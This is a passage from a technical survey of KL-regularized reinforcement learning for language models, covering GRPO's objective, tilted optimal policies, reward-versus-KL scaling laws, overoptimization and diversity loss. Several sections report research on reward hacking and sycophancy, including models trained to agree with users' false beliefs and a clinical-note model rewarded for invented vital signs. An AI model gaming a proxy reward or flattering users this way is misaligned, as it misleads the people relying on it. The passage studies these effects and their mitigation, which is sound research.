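GRPO is the dominant algorithm for training with checkable rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that its original form optimizes an objective other than J, although Dymetman describes GRPO as optimizing J. GRPO draws a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also puts K3 in the loss, so its penalty acts as forward KL.

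Vojnovic and Yun look for stationary policies, meaning policies that GRPO's own updates would leave in place. With very large groups, the advantage A(y) is the reward's distance from the policy's average reward, measured in standard deviations. The stationary policy then satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − A(y)/β )

Since A depends on π, this equation has to be solved for π, whereas the formula for π* gives the policy directly. With pass/fail rewards, if a policy passes with probability p, each passing answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). The equation gives positive probabilities only if this advantage is below β, so p must exceed 1/(1 + β²), whatever the reference model's pass rate. The table compares the two solutions at β = 0.228, the value at which π* raises a 10% pass rate to 90%.

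| Pass rate of the reference model | Pass rate of π* | Pass rate of the stationary GRPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 96% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 95% |

The penalty keeps pass rates low on hard problems under J, but barely does so under GRPO's effective objective, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. At β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in Hugging Face's training library, the stationary pass rate is above 99.8% for any prompt that the reference model can solve at all. A training run may fall far short of this on the hardest prompts. If the pass rate is 0.01% and each group has 16 responses, only about one group in 600 contains a correct answer, and the others give no reward signal.

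The stationary policy still keeps the reference model's relative odds among correct answers, because the formula depends on a response only through its reward. GRPO and J share this property and differ only in how far they raise the pass rate.

The differences are larger for graded rewards. In a group of two, the better response always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so training uses only the order of the rewards. Raising C's reward from 2 to 100 in the toy case would not affect training, but π* would then give C almost all the probability.

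Vojnovic and Yun show that using the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref) for the penalty and not dividing by the standard deviation of reward would together restore the tilted distribution. The first change alone also gives an exponential formula, but with β multiplied by the standard deviation of reward under the policy. This standard deviation depends on the solution, and they give an example with more than one stationary policy.

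### The path of training

Some recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty. Dymetman mentions two from 2025, including the open-source system DAPO. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes is optimal, so the objective does not determine which one a run approaches. That depends on the path training takes, and one idealized path follows the tilted distributions exactly.

Suppose each response has its own logit and the code can compute the average reward exactly. Ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward r̄ changes the logit of y at the rate

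π(y) · ( r(y) − r̄ )

The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes, in KL divergence, and not by how much the logits change. For this policy, the effect is to remove the factor π(y). Each logit then rises at the rate r(y) − r̄, and softmax ignores r̄ because it is the same for every response. After time t, the policy is

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( t · r(y) )

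This is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t, so stopping at t = 10 without a penalty gives exactly the policy that a penalty with β = 0.1 would give at convergence. The result also holds for finite steps. Each step of size η multiplies every probability by exp(ηr) and normalizes, and the exponents add over repeated steps with the same reward.

With the penalty added, the natural gradient still follows this path, but more slowly. At time t the policy is the tilted distribution for a penalty weight of β/(1 − e^(−βt)), which starts infinite and falls towards β. A run that stops early therefore ends at the optimal policy for a stronger penalty than its developer chose.

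Ordinary gradient ascent leaves the path at once. In the toy case, the average reward is 0.35, so the first update changes the logits at these rates:

- A: 0.70 × (0 − 0.35) = −0.245
- B: 0.25 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.1625
- C: 0.05 × (2 − 0.35) = 0.0825

B's logit rises about twice as fast as C's, although C has the higher reward, because B is five times as common. A tilt would instead raise C's logit faster. Following the gradient numerically until the average reward matches that of π* at β = 1 gives quite a different policy:

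| Policy | A, B, C | Average reward | KL from π_ref (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π* at β = 1 | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 | 0.811 | 0.252 |
| Ordinary gradient, no penalty | 0.284, 0.621, 0.095 | 0.811 | 0.370 |

The ordinary gradient reaches the same reward with nearly 50% more divergence. Later on its path, B rises to about 72% before C starts to replace it, while no tilted distribution in this example gives B more than about 40%. Both paths end with C almost all the time, so they can't be distinguished by their start and end alone. When several answers are equally good, the ends can differ too, because the ordinary gradient raises the more common ones faster, whereas a tilt keeps their relative odds fixed.

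If the code includes the correct penalty and every response has its own logit, π* is the only stationary point of ordinary gradient ascent, but reaching it may take extremely long. The update to each logit is proportional to the response's current probability, so a response that has become very rare recovers very slowly. Dymetman saw this when repeating the 27-sequence experiment with a policy class that contains the target. At small β, gradient ascent still collapsed onto almost a single sequence, because early updates raised the pass rate faster than they spread probability over the passing answers. The gradient was nearly zero at the collapsed policy, even though that policy wasn't a true optimum. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, which suggests lowering β in stages.

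Real runs follow neither path exactly, because a network shares its parameters across responses, so making one response more likely also changes others like it, and because common optimizers rescale each parameter's updates. The toy paths still show that two methods can maximize the same reward from the same starting point and pass through quite different policies. The argument for ignoring the algorithm therefore no longer holds when a recipe has no penalty.

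### How close trained policies come

Rearranging the identity gives a direct way to measure the distance from a trained policy to π*:

KL(π ‖ π*) = log Z − J(π)/β

J(π) is easy to estimate from the trained policy's own responses. Estimating log Z is harder because Z is an average over the reference model's responses, and rare high rewards can dominate it. When the response set is small, an exact sum avoids this problem. In Tang and Munos's simulations with 100 responses, training with the correct gradient steadily reduced KL(π ‖ π*) until it levelled off, at a value that shrank as the samples per update increased from 4 to 64. Sampling noise alone therefore kept the policy from reaching π*, even though the objective was correct and the policy class contained π*.

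Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated a learner with five possible actions whose rewards it had to discover by trial. Over a million rounds, the policy's total variation distance from π* fell towards zero. This is an easier test than one that uses gradient steps, which could fail, because the algorithm estimates the rewards and puts the estimates straight into the formula for π*. The experiment therefore measures only how quickly errors in the reward estimates stop affecting the policy. They also bound the shortfall in J by the average squared error of the estimates divided by β, so a small β requires more accurate estimates.

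*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) derives lower and upper bounds on log Z for language models, which can be used instead of computing it. In their simplest form, both bounds are averages of r(y)/β − log(q(y)/π_ref(y)), where q is any policy that gives every response some probability. The lower bound averages over responses drawn from q and is KL(q ‖ π*) below log Z. The upper bound averages over responses drawn from π* and is KL(π* ‖ q) above log Z. In the toy case at β = 1, using the reference model as q gives bounds of 0.35 and 0.811, and the true value is 0.559.

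The gap between the bounds is the sum of the two divergences, so if the gap is narrow, q is close to π* in both directions. A policy that has collapsed onto a few good responses may have a small first divergence but will have a large second one. The upper bound needs samples from π*, which are hard to obtain for a long response. Sequential Monte Carlo helps by extending many partial responses in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and discarding the rest. The "twist" is a learned estimate of how promising a partial response is, and the soft value V would be the ideal twist.

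Samplers of this kind can also be compared with trained models, since they involve no reward training. For example, the approximate sampler that Tomihari and Sato applied to mathematics problems targets a tilted distribution directly. If a trained model behaves differently from a good sampler for the same π*, the formula for π* alone cannot explain the trained model's behaviour.

Another test is whether different algorithms end up in the same place. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared PPO with a method built around the formula for π*. Their method, KLQ, predicts the value of choosing token a after prefix s as

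Q(s, a) = β · log( π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) + V(s)

and trains the network to make these predictions match the rewards and penalties that follow. The policy is always the tilt of the reference model by its own value predictions, so if the predictions are optimal, the policy is π*. PPO has no such built-in link and adjusts token probabilities according to estimated advantages.

Brown and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter Pythia models with both methods, on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on single replies in a dialogue (Anthropic's HH dataset). They varied β and plotted the final reward against the KL divergence from the reference model. The two methods traced similar curves on both datasets, within considerable noise. No policy can earn a higher average reward than the tilted distribution at the same KL divergence, so the curves would be similar if both methods came close to π*,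 but also if both fell short of that limit by a similar amount. The plots do not include the limit.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, KLQ's responses beat PPO's at every β on both datasets, even though the two methods had similar curves. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, with the responses shown in both orders, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. If the preference is real, two runs with the same reward model, reference model and β can match on reward and divergence and still produce noticeably different responses, in which case at most one of them could have reached π*.

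## How reward and behaviour change as the policy moves from the reference

As β falls, the tilted distribution moves away from the reference model and towards the highest-scoring responses. Exact rules link reward, KL divergence and every other trait along this path. Trained models follow the general shape of the predictions, but reinforcement learning moves further from the reference in KL divergence than best-of-n does for the same improvement. True reward can rise and then fall along the path even if the trained policy matches the tilted distribution exactly.

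### Rates of change along the tilted path

Let t = 1/β be the strength of the tilt, so that t = 0 gives the reference model. The derivative of log Z with respect to t is the average reward r̄ under the tilted distribution. The second derivative is the variance of the reward, a standard fact that *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses. The KL divergence from the reference model is t·r̄ − log Z, and *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) differentiates it to get the second of these rates:

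change in r̄ per unit of t = Var(r)

change in KL per unit of t = t · Var(r)

Both variances are computed under the current tilted distribution. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the slope of reward against KL divergence, which is 1/t, or β. At the optimum for β = 0.1, an extra 0.01 nats of divergence adds about 0.001 to the reward. The slope falls as the tilt strengthens, so each further nat adds less reward. In the toy case, going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 adds 0.574 to the reward and 0.854 nats to the divergence. The average slope is 0.67, which lies between the two values of β, as expected.

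The same calculation works for any other trait g(y), such as a response's length or a label that is 1 if the response agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of a response's probability changes at the rate r(y) − r̄, so the average of g changes at the rate Cov(g, r), a rule that also appears in *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025). The average of g therefore rises exactly when g covaries positively with reward among the responses the policy currently gives. This covariance can change sign as the policy moves from the reference. For B in the toy case, it does so at β = 0.76, where the average reward reaches B's reward of 1.

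### The square-root law

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) shifts its mean by σ²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), and eliminating β gives

gain in average reward = σ · √(2 · KL)

If rewards under the reference model are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average reward above μ by more than σ√(2 · KL). By the identity for J, the gain of any policy is at most β · KL plus β times the logarithm of the reference average of exp((r − μ)/β). For normal rewards the second term is σ²/(2β), and choosing the β that minimizes the sum gives the bound.

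Rewards are called sub-Gaussian if, for some constant σ, that second term never exceeds σ²/(2β). The same limit applies to all sub-Gaussian rewards. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this and notes that no algorithm can exceed the limit. For rewards with somewhat heavier tails, the limit includes an extra term proportional to KL. In the earlier example with exponentially distributed rewards, the optimal policy at β = 1.1 gains 10 in reward at a KL of 7.6 nats, while the square-root term alone would allow a gain of only 3.9. Heavy-tailed rewards have no limit, as shown earlier.

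The constant σ can be larger than the standard deviation of the reward. The toy rewards have a standard deviation of 0.572. Using this as σ would limit the gain to 0.406 at 0.252 nats, but π* at β = 1 gains 0.461. Any reward with a range of 2 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1, which gives a valid limit of 0.710. When J averages over many prompts with normally distributed rewards, σ² is the average variance within a prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts don't affect it.

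A square-root curve is weak evidence that a policy follows the tilted path. Suppose a small training step changes the log-probability of each response by h(y). The gain grows in proportion to the size of the step and the KL divergence grows with its square, so the gain is proportional to √KL whatever h is:

gain ≈ corr(h, r) · σ · √(2 · KL)

Here σ is the standard deviation, and the correlation is taken under the reference model. A tilt has a correlation of 1. The first step of ordinary gradient ascent in the toy case has a correlation of 0.90, so it also produces a square-root curve, but with a 10% lower slope. Testing for a tilt therefore requires measuring the curve's slope as well as its shape.

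The law also gives the size of side effects. If length and reward are jointly normal with a correlation of only 0.2, a tilt of 10 nats increases mean response length by 0.2 × √20, or about 0.89 standard deviations.

### A test on agreement with the user

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the covariance rule to sycophancy, defined as agreement with a user's false belief. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among the reference model's responses with the trait, and m₀ the average among those without it. The tilt multiplies the odds of the trait by m₁/m₀. When the tilt is weak, whether the odds rise or fall depends only on which group has the higher average reward. When the tilt is strong, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can raise the odds of agreement even if agreeing responses have a lower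 average reward.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds with which labelers prefer the agreeing response. Labelers could therefore prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward model that favours correction on average, if they overwhelmingly prefer the correction in some of the other pairs.

To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then ran best-of-n separately on the prompts where agreement scored higher and those where correction did. As n grew, sycophancy increased in the first group and decreased in the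 second.

This supports the covariance rule's prediction about direction, but best-of-n has its own version of the rule, which uses the covariance between the trait and a power of the response's reward rank. For reinforcement learning, there is only one comparison, which pools all the prompts. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its starting point, even though the reward favoured correction on most prompts. This is compatible with the rule because a few large increases can outweigh many small decreases. A separate comparison for each group of prompts would have been a better test.

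### Early measurements of reward against KL divergence

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters with PPO and found that reward rose roughly linearly with √KL. They explain this with the small-step argument above and infer that most of the training stayed in the region where it applies. The linear trend doesn't establish this, because with normally distributed rewards the relationship stays linear at any distance. They also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Mroueh's theorem establishes a bound of this shape, but Bai and colleagues did not compare their slopes with σ√2, so it is unclear how close their runs came to it.

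Bai and colleagues used a penalty weight of β = 0.001, and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats. If rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy would be 500,000 nats from the reference model at β = 0.001 and 100 nats away at β ≈ 0.07. The runs evidently stopped long before the penalty mattered, so the stated β could not be used to predict where training would end. Bai and colleagues say the penalty may have been unnecessary.

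Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality as a policy earns more proxy reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and supplied the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, on which they trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized each proxy with PPO or best-of-n, mostly using a policy of 1.2 billion parameters. With d = √KL, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

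best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward declined only after more optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near d = 0, because its infinite slope there violates the square-root limit. Gao and colleagues note this problem and say that other forms fitted worse.

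"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold reward, and also to lower it through overoptimization. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, though PPO, the reinforcement learning method, peaked at a somewhat higher gold reward. The paper concludes that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods.

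### What the difference means for algorithm independence

All tilted distributions for a given reference model and proxy lie on a single curve of reward against KL divergence. If PPO and best-of-n both produced tilted distributions, their results would fall on the same curve. They don't, so at least one method must produce something else. PPO is the more likely one, because best-of-n comes close to the maximum possible reward when rewards are normally distributed. At n = 1,000, it gains 3.24σ, and the maximum at its divergence of 5.9 nats is 3.44σ.

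The experiment doesn't refute the formula for π*, because Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their PPO runs. Without a penalty, the objective doesn't discourage KL divergence, so the policy can drift in ways that increase the divergence without affecting reward. In one set of runs, they tried several penalty weights. At a given divergence, a penalty raised the proxy reward, as the theory predicts, but made no measurable difference to the gold reward, so it acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on other training settings.

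Later comparisons also suggest that standard RLHF falls short of the best possible curve. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tested a method that spreads the final reward over the tokens of a response. The method earned more reward than standard RLHF at almost every KL divergence, so the standard runs must have been below the tilted curve. Brown and colleagues compared PPO and KLQ and found that reward did not rise consistently with KL divergence as β varied, although it always does along the tilted path. They attribute this to noise in training.

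The reward, the reference model and the final KL divergence are not enough to predict what a PPO run produces. The gold reward rises and then falls in other settings too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for this pattern in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same pattern in models trained for legal reasoning, where the decline was partly a switch to a different kind of output and not simply a loss of ability.

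### How much preference data supports

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one. For M comparisons, they prove that

gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL part is the square-root law. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of N independent normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. With little data, extra KL divergence can't help. They recommend a divergence of about log(pM). If p were 1, this would be roughly 6 nats for 600 comparisons and 13 for 300,000. Doubling the gain would require about the fourth power of the number of comparisons.

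The proof assumes that the gold rewards of different responses are independent, so a label gives no information about similar responses. Real reward models are useful because they generalize, and p is only a rough substitute for that generalization. Support for the formula therefore has to come from experiments.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In the noisy setting, about a third of the labels differed from the gold ranking. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from the reference model. They found the highest gold reward that best-of-n or tilting could reach with each proxy, then fitted it as a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). The table gives R², the share of the variation that the fit explains.

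| Proxy size and labels | Best-of-n | Tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion, exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion, exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The peak clearly grows much more slowly than M or √M. It is harder to tell whether it grows as √(log M) or log M, because log M only doubles over the tested range. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, log M fits almost as well as √(log M), with an R² of 0.990 for best-of-n. For the larger proxies with exact labels, statistical tests favour √(log M).

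Aouad and colleagues didn't train the tilted policy. They computed it by weighting each of the 8,192 sampled responses in proportion to exp(r/β), with the proxy as r. Both columns therefore describe ways of selecting from the same samples, and neither involves the problems of gradient training, so their close match doesn't show that the choice of algorithm is unimportant. Reweighting 8,192 equally weighted samples also can't move the distribution more than log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, from the uniform one, and PPO runs often go much further. The experiment shows that best-of-n and the approximate optimal policy benefit similarly from more data. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies to future work.

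### Over-optimization without a training failure

Over-optimization means that the gold reward falls while the proxy reward continues to rise. This can happen even with the exact optimal policy, so the training algorithm is not always the cause. By the covariance rule, tilting by a proxy changes the average gold reward at the rate Cov(gold, proxy) under the current policy. The average gold reward peaks when this covariance reaches zero and falls once it is negative.

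Suppose that C, the highest-scoring answer in the toy case, is really flattery, so that the gold rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 0, while the proxy still gives them 0, 1 and 2. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.66 on the reference model's responses, which would look respectable in a validation test. For each β, the average gold reward of the policy that exactly maximizes J for the proxy is the probability of B. This is 0.25 under the reference model. As β decreases, it rises to a peak of 0.40 at β = 0.76, then falls below 0.25 once β is less than 0.38. At β = 0.1 it is 0.0002.

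Dandapanthula and colleagues show the same effect with a real language model. They asked it trivia questions after the user had endorsed a wrong answer, and allowed only two responses, the correct answer and the user's. This let them compute the tilted distribution exactly, without training the model. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Tilting it at β = 0.25 by the scores of a judge that favours agreement raised the error rate to 37.7%.

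Independent normal noise in the proxy can't make the gold reward decline, because the tilt acts on the two separately, as shown earlier. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps giving higher scores to longer answers after extra length has stopped helping.

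Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that the average gold reward along the tilted or best-of-n path either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They state it for any bounded, nonnegative gold reward, but it fails for some of these. One counterexample has four responses with proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, gold rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities in the ratio 1 : 0.1 : 0.001 : 0.000001. The average gold reward is 0.09 under the reference model, 0.61 at β = 0.29, 0.39 at β = 0.17 and 0.90 at β = 0.11, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if the gold reward, as a function of the proxy reward, rises to one peak and then falls. Otherwise, the first peak in the average gold reward may not be the highest point on the path.

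### Changing the target

When the optimal policy is bad, a more accurate optimizer only reaches it more reliably. One remedy is to choose β so that the tilt stops where the gold reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm does this using samples with both proxy and gold scores. The policy still can't be better than the best point on the proxy's path. In the flattery example, that point has a gold reward of 0.40, while tilting by the gold reward itself would reach 0.71 at the same KL divergence.

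Moving further from the reference requires a better reward. Bai and colleagues repeatedly collected human comparisons of their latest models' responses, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy. In a controlled test with the same number of comparisons, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose data included these newer responses. But each round needs more labels and another training run.

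Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which responses to label when experts can check only a few. Their answer, envelope sampling, has these steps:

1. Train a policy against the uncorrected judge.
2. Consider every reward within a chosen distance of the judge's scores, and find the highest probability that each response could have under the optimal policy for any of them. Normalizing these maximum probabilities gives the envelope distribution.
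3. Draw responses from the envelope and have experts label them.
4. Correct the judge using the labels, and train the original reference model again with the corrected scores.

Computing the envelope requires only the policy from step 1. The envelope gives that policy's rarer responses more relative weight, so the labels cover mistakes that a slightly different judge would amplify. Of all sampling distributions, it has the smallest worst-case coverage factor in the bound on the loss from a wrong reward.

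In the trivia experiment, 256 labels on the original model's answers left the error above 33%, because those answers were nearly always correct and so didn't reveal the judge's mistakes. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope, the error fell to 2.1%. Finding every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

They also tested the method on a model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes and therefore overvalued notes with invented vital signs. A stronger language model supplied the reference ratings, and another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight rated notes. They then trained the note-writing model with DPO.

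| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the harm, but it barely improved quality over the untrained model. No physician rated the notes. The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's scores, and a developer usually can't check that assumption.

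If the developer knows which trait is the problem, penalizing it may be enough. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting β · log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing responses, when that term is positive, restores the reference model's rate of agreement. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the original optimum among all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model. They did not test the penalty in training, and it depends on a reliable detector of agreement, which the policy might learn to fool.

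*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead assumes only that the true reward has correlation ρ with the proxy, and maximizes the worst true reward consistent with this. Let G be the proxy gain in standard deviations and χ² the chi-squared divergence from the reference model. The guaranteed true gain, also in standard deviations, is

ρ · G − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ² − G² )

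This refines Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier bound. The part of the policy's shift that is linear in the proxy accounts for G² of the divergence. Errors uncorrelated with the proxy can do harm only through the rest.

The reference model can change too. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) raise its probabilities to a power and multiply them by powers of several other models' probabilities or exponentiated rewards. A small set of gold labels determines the exponents, which can be negative if a proxy is misleading enough. In their experiments on visual questions and school mathematics, this reduced reward hacking without lowering performance. The benefit of adding models depends on how much their errors overlap. In their simplified analysis of yes-or-no questions, sixteen models that are each right 69% of the time are together right 98% of the time if their errors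 are independent. With an error correlation of 0.25, they are right 82% of the time, and adding more models cannot raise this above 84%.

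## Why trained models lose diversity

Language models often give less varied responses after fine-tuning than before. If a model keeps giving nearly the same response when many others would be as good, researchers call this mode collapse. One explanation is that the optimal policy is narrow, in which case better training would make the model even less varied. The other is that the optimal policy is broader, but training produces a narrower one.

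Some of the diversity loss may come before reward training. Developers usually start by training the pretrained model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the result becomes the reference model. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of 7-billion-parameter models write short stories at each stage of training. As measured by a pretrained model from the other family, the stories became 9% less surprising per token in one family and 25% in the other after supervised fine-tuning, with no further drop after DPO.

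Diversity is distinct from predictability, and the evidence is mixed on which training stage reduces it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, while Nik Khah and Bahreini cite one that attributes much of the loss to supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) may reconcile these results, since it finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. The objective J takes the reference model as given, so it can explain only changes in diversity that occur after that model is trained.

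### When the optimum is narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings make the optimal policy narrow. They base this on the odds formula for the tilted distribution, which multiplies the reference odds of two responses by exp(reward difference/β).

When β is small, this factor is enormous even for modest differences in reward. Suppose the reference model gives two poems equally often and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring poem e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as often, even though the difference in scores may be only noise in the reward model. The other poem's probability is nonzero but below 10⁻⁴³, so no user will ever see it. Nonzero probabilities therefore don't rule out mode collapse, although *Adversarial Training for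 Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents it because every response keeps a nonzero probability.

When two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps their reference odds at every β. If B and C in the toy case both pass a check and A fails, B stays five times as common as C. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability, so they count this result as a collapse, even though the reference model was equally lopsided. Keeping the reference odds explains why training doesn't make rare correct answers more common relative to other correct ones, but not why they would become rarer.

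A higher reward can offset a lower reference probability. In one example, the more common response has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one has a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The optimal policy produces both equally often when β = (1 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05) = 0.132. It favours the common response at a larger β and the rarer one at a smaller β. With dozens of good responses, usually no single β makes them all equally likely.

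Switching to a forward-KL penalty doesn't necessarily help preserve diversity, because under either penalty the optimal policy can be broad or narrow depending on β, the rewards and the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the textbook contrast between minimizing reverse KL, which seeks one mode of a target, and minimizing forward KL, which covers all of them, applies when the policy class is too small to match the target. They also prove that maximizing reward with a forward-KL penalty is generally not the same as minimizing forward KL to any fixed target.

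### Changing the reward to spread probability

GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives. For every response y whose reward reaches a threshold, their method, MARA, substitutes

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) )

where z is the good response that the reference model gives most often. In the tilted distribution, π_ref(y) then cancels, so all good responses have the same probability. In the pass/fail version of the toy case at β = 0.1, C's reward rises from 1 to 1.161, and the optimal policy gives B and C half the time each.

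Among good responses, MARA's modified objective amounts to an entropy bonus without a reference model, which favours long and random text, as shown earlier. A program that checks only the final answer accepts pages of nonsense followed by the right number. Such responses far outnumber sensible ones, so giving them all equal probability would make the exact optimum mostly nonsense. Any practical benefit therefore has to come from the direction in which MARA pushes training rather than from reaching its optimum.

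In a first test, the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 was trained to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Under ordinary KL penalties, all but one run ended up giving only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs gave both about equally often. In a second test, a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model was trained on user prompts, and ten answers were sampled for each test prompt. RLOO in the table is a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO.

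| Training | Score from a separate reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version's gain, at about two standard errors, is larger than noise. Ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so MARA had little to restore on this measure. Diversity of meaning did fall, and MARA didn't restore it.

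They also trained models that write molecules as strings of text, rewarding molecules that bind to a target protein and are easy to synthesize. Within 10,000 reward evaluations, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-reward molecules on one task and 5,635 on a harder one. The standard method, REINVENT, found 6,569 and 5,433. With a stricter reward threshold on the harder task, the best of three REINVENT settings found slightly more than the best MARA setting (1,488 against 1,404), so part of MARA's advantage may depend on tuning.

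### Majority preferences and typical text

Labelers often disagree, and the optimal policy can turn a modest majority into near unanimity even if the reward model captures their preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer response X to response Y, and the reference model produces both equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward difference is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The optimal policy produces X 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98.3% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.03, it produces Y about once in 740,000 responses.

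Setting β = 1 isn't enough to match the labelers. If the reference model produced X nine times as often as Y, the optimal policy would choose X 93% of the time. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy term whose optimum reproduces the preference model's own probabilities. However, this removes the influence of the reference model, which keeps ordinary text fluent.

Preferences may also favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model the reward as a response's true quality plus α times its log-probability under the reference model. Substituting this into the tilt gives

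π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y)/β )

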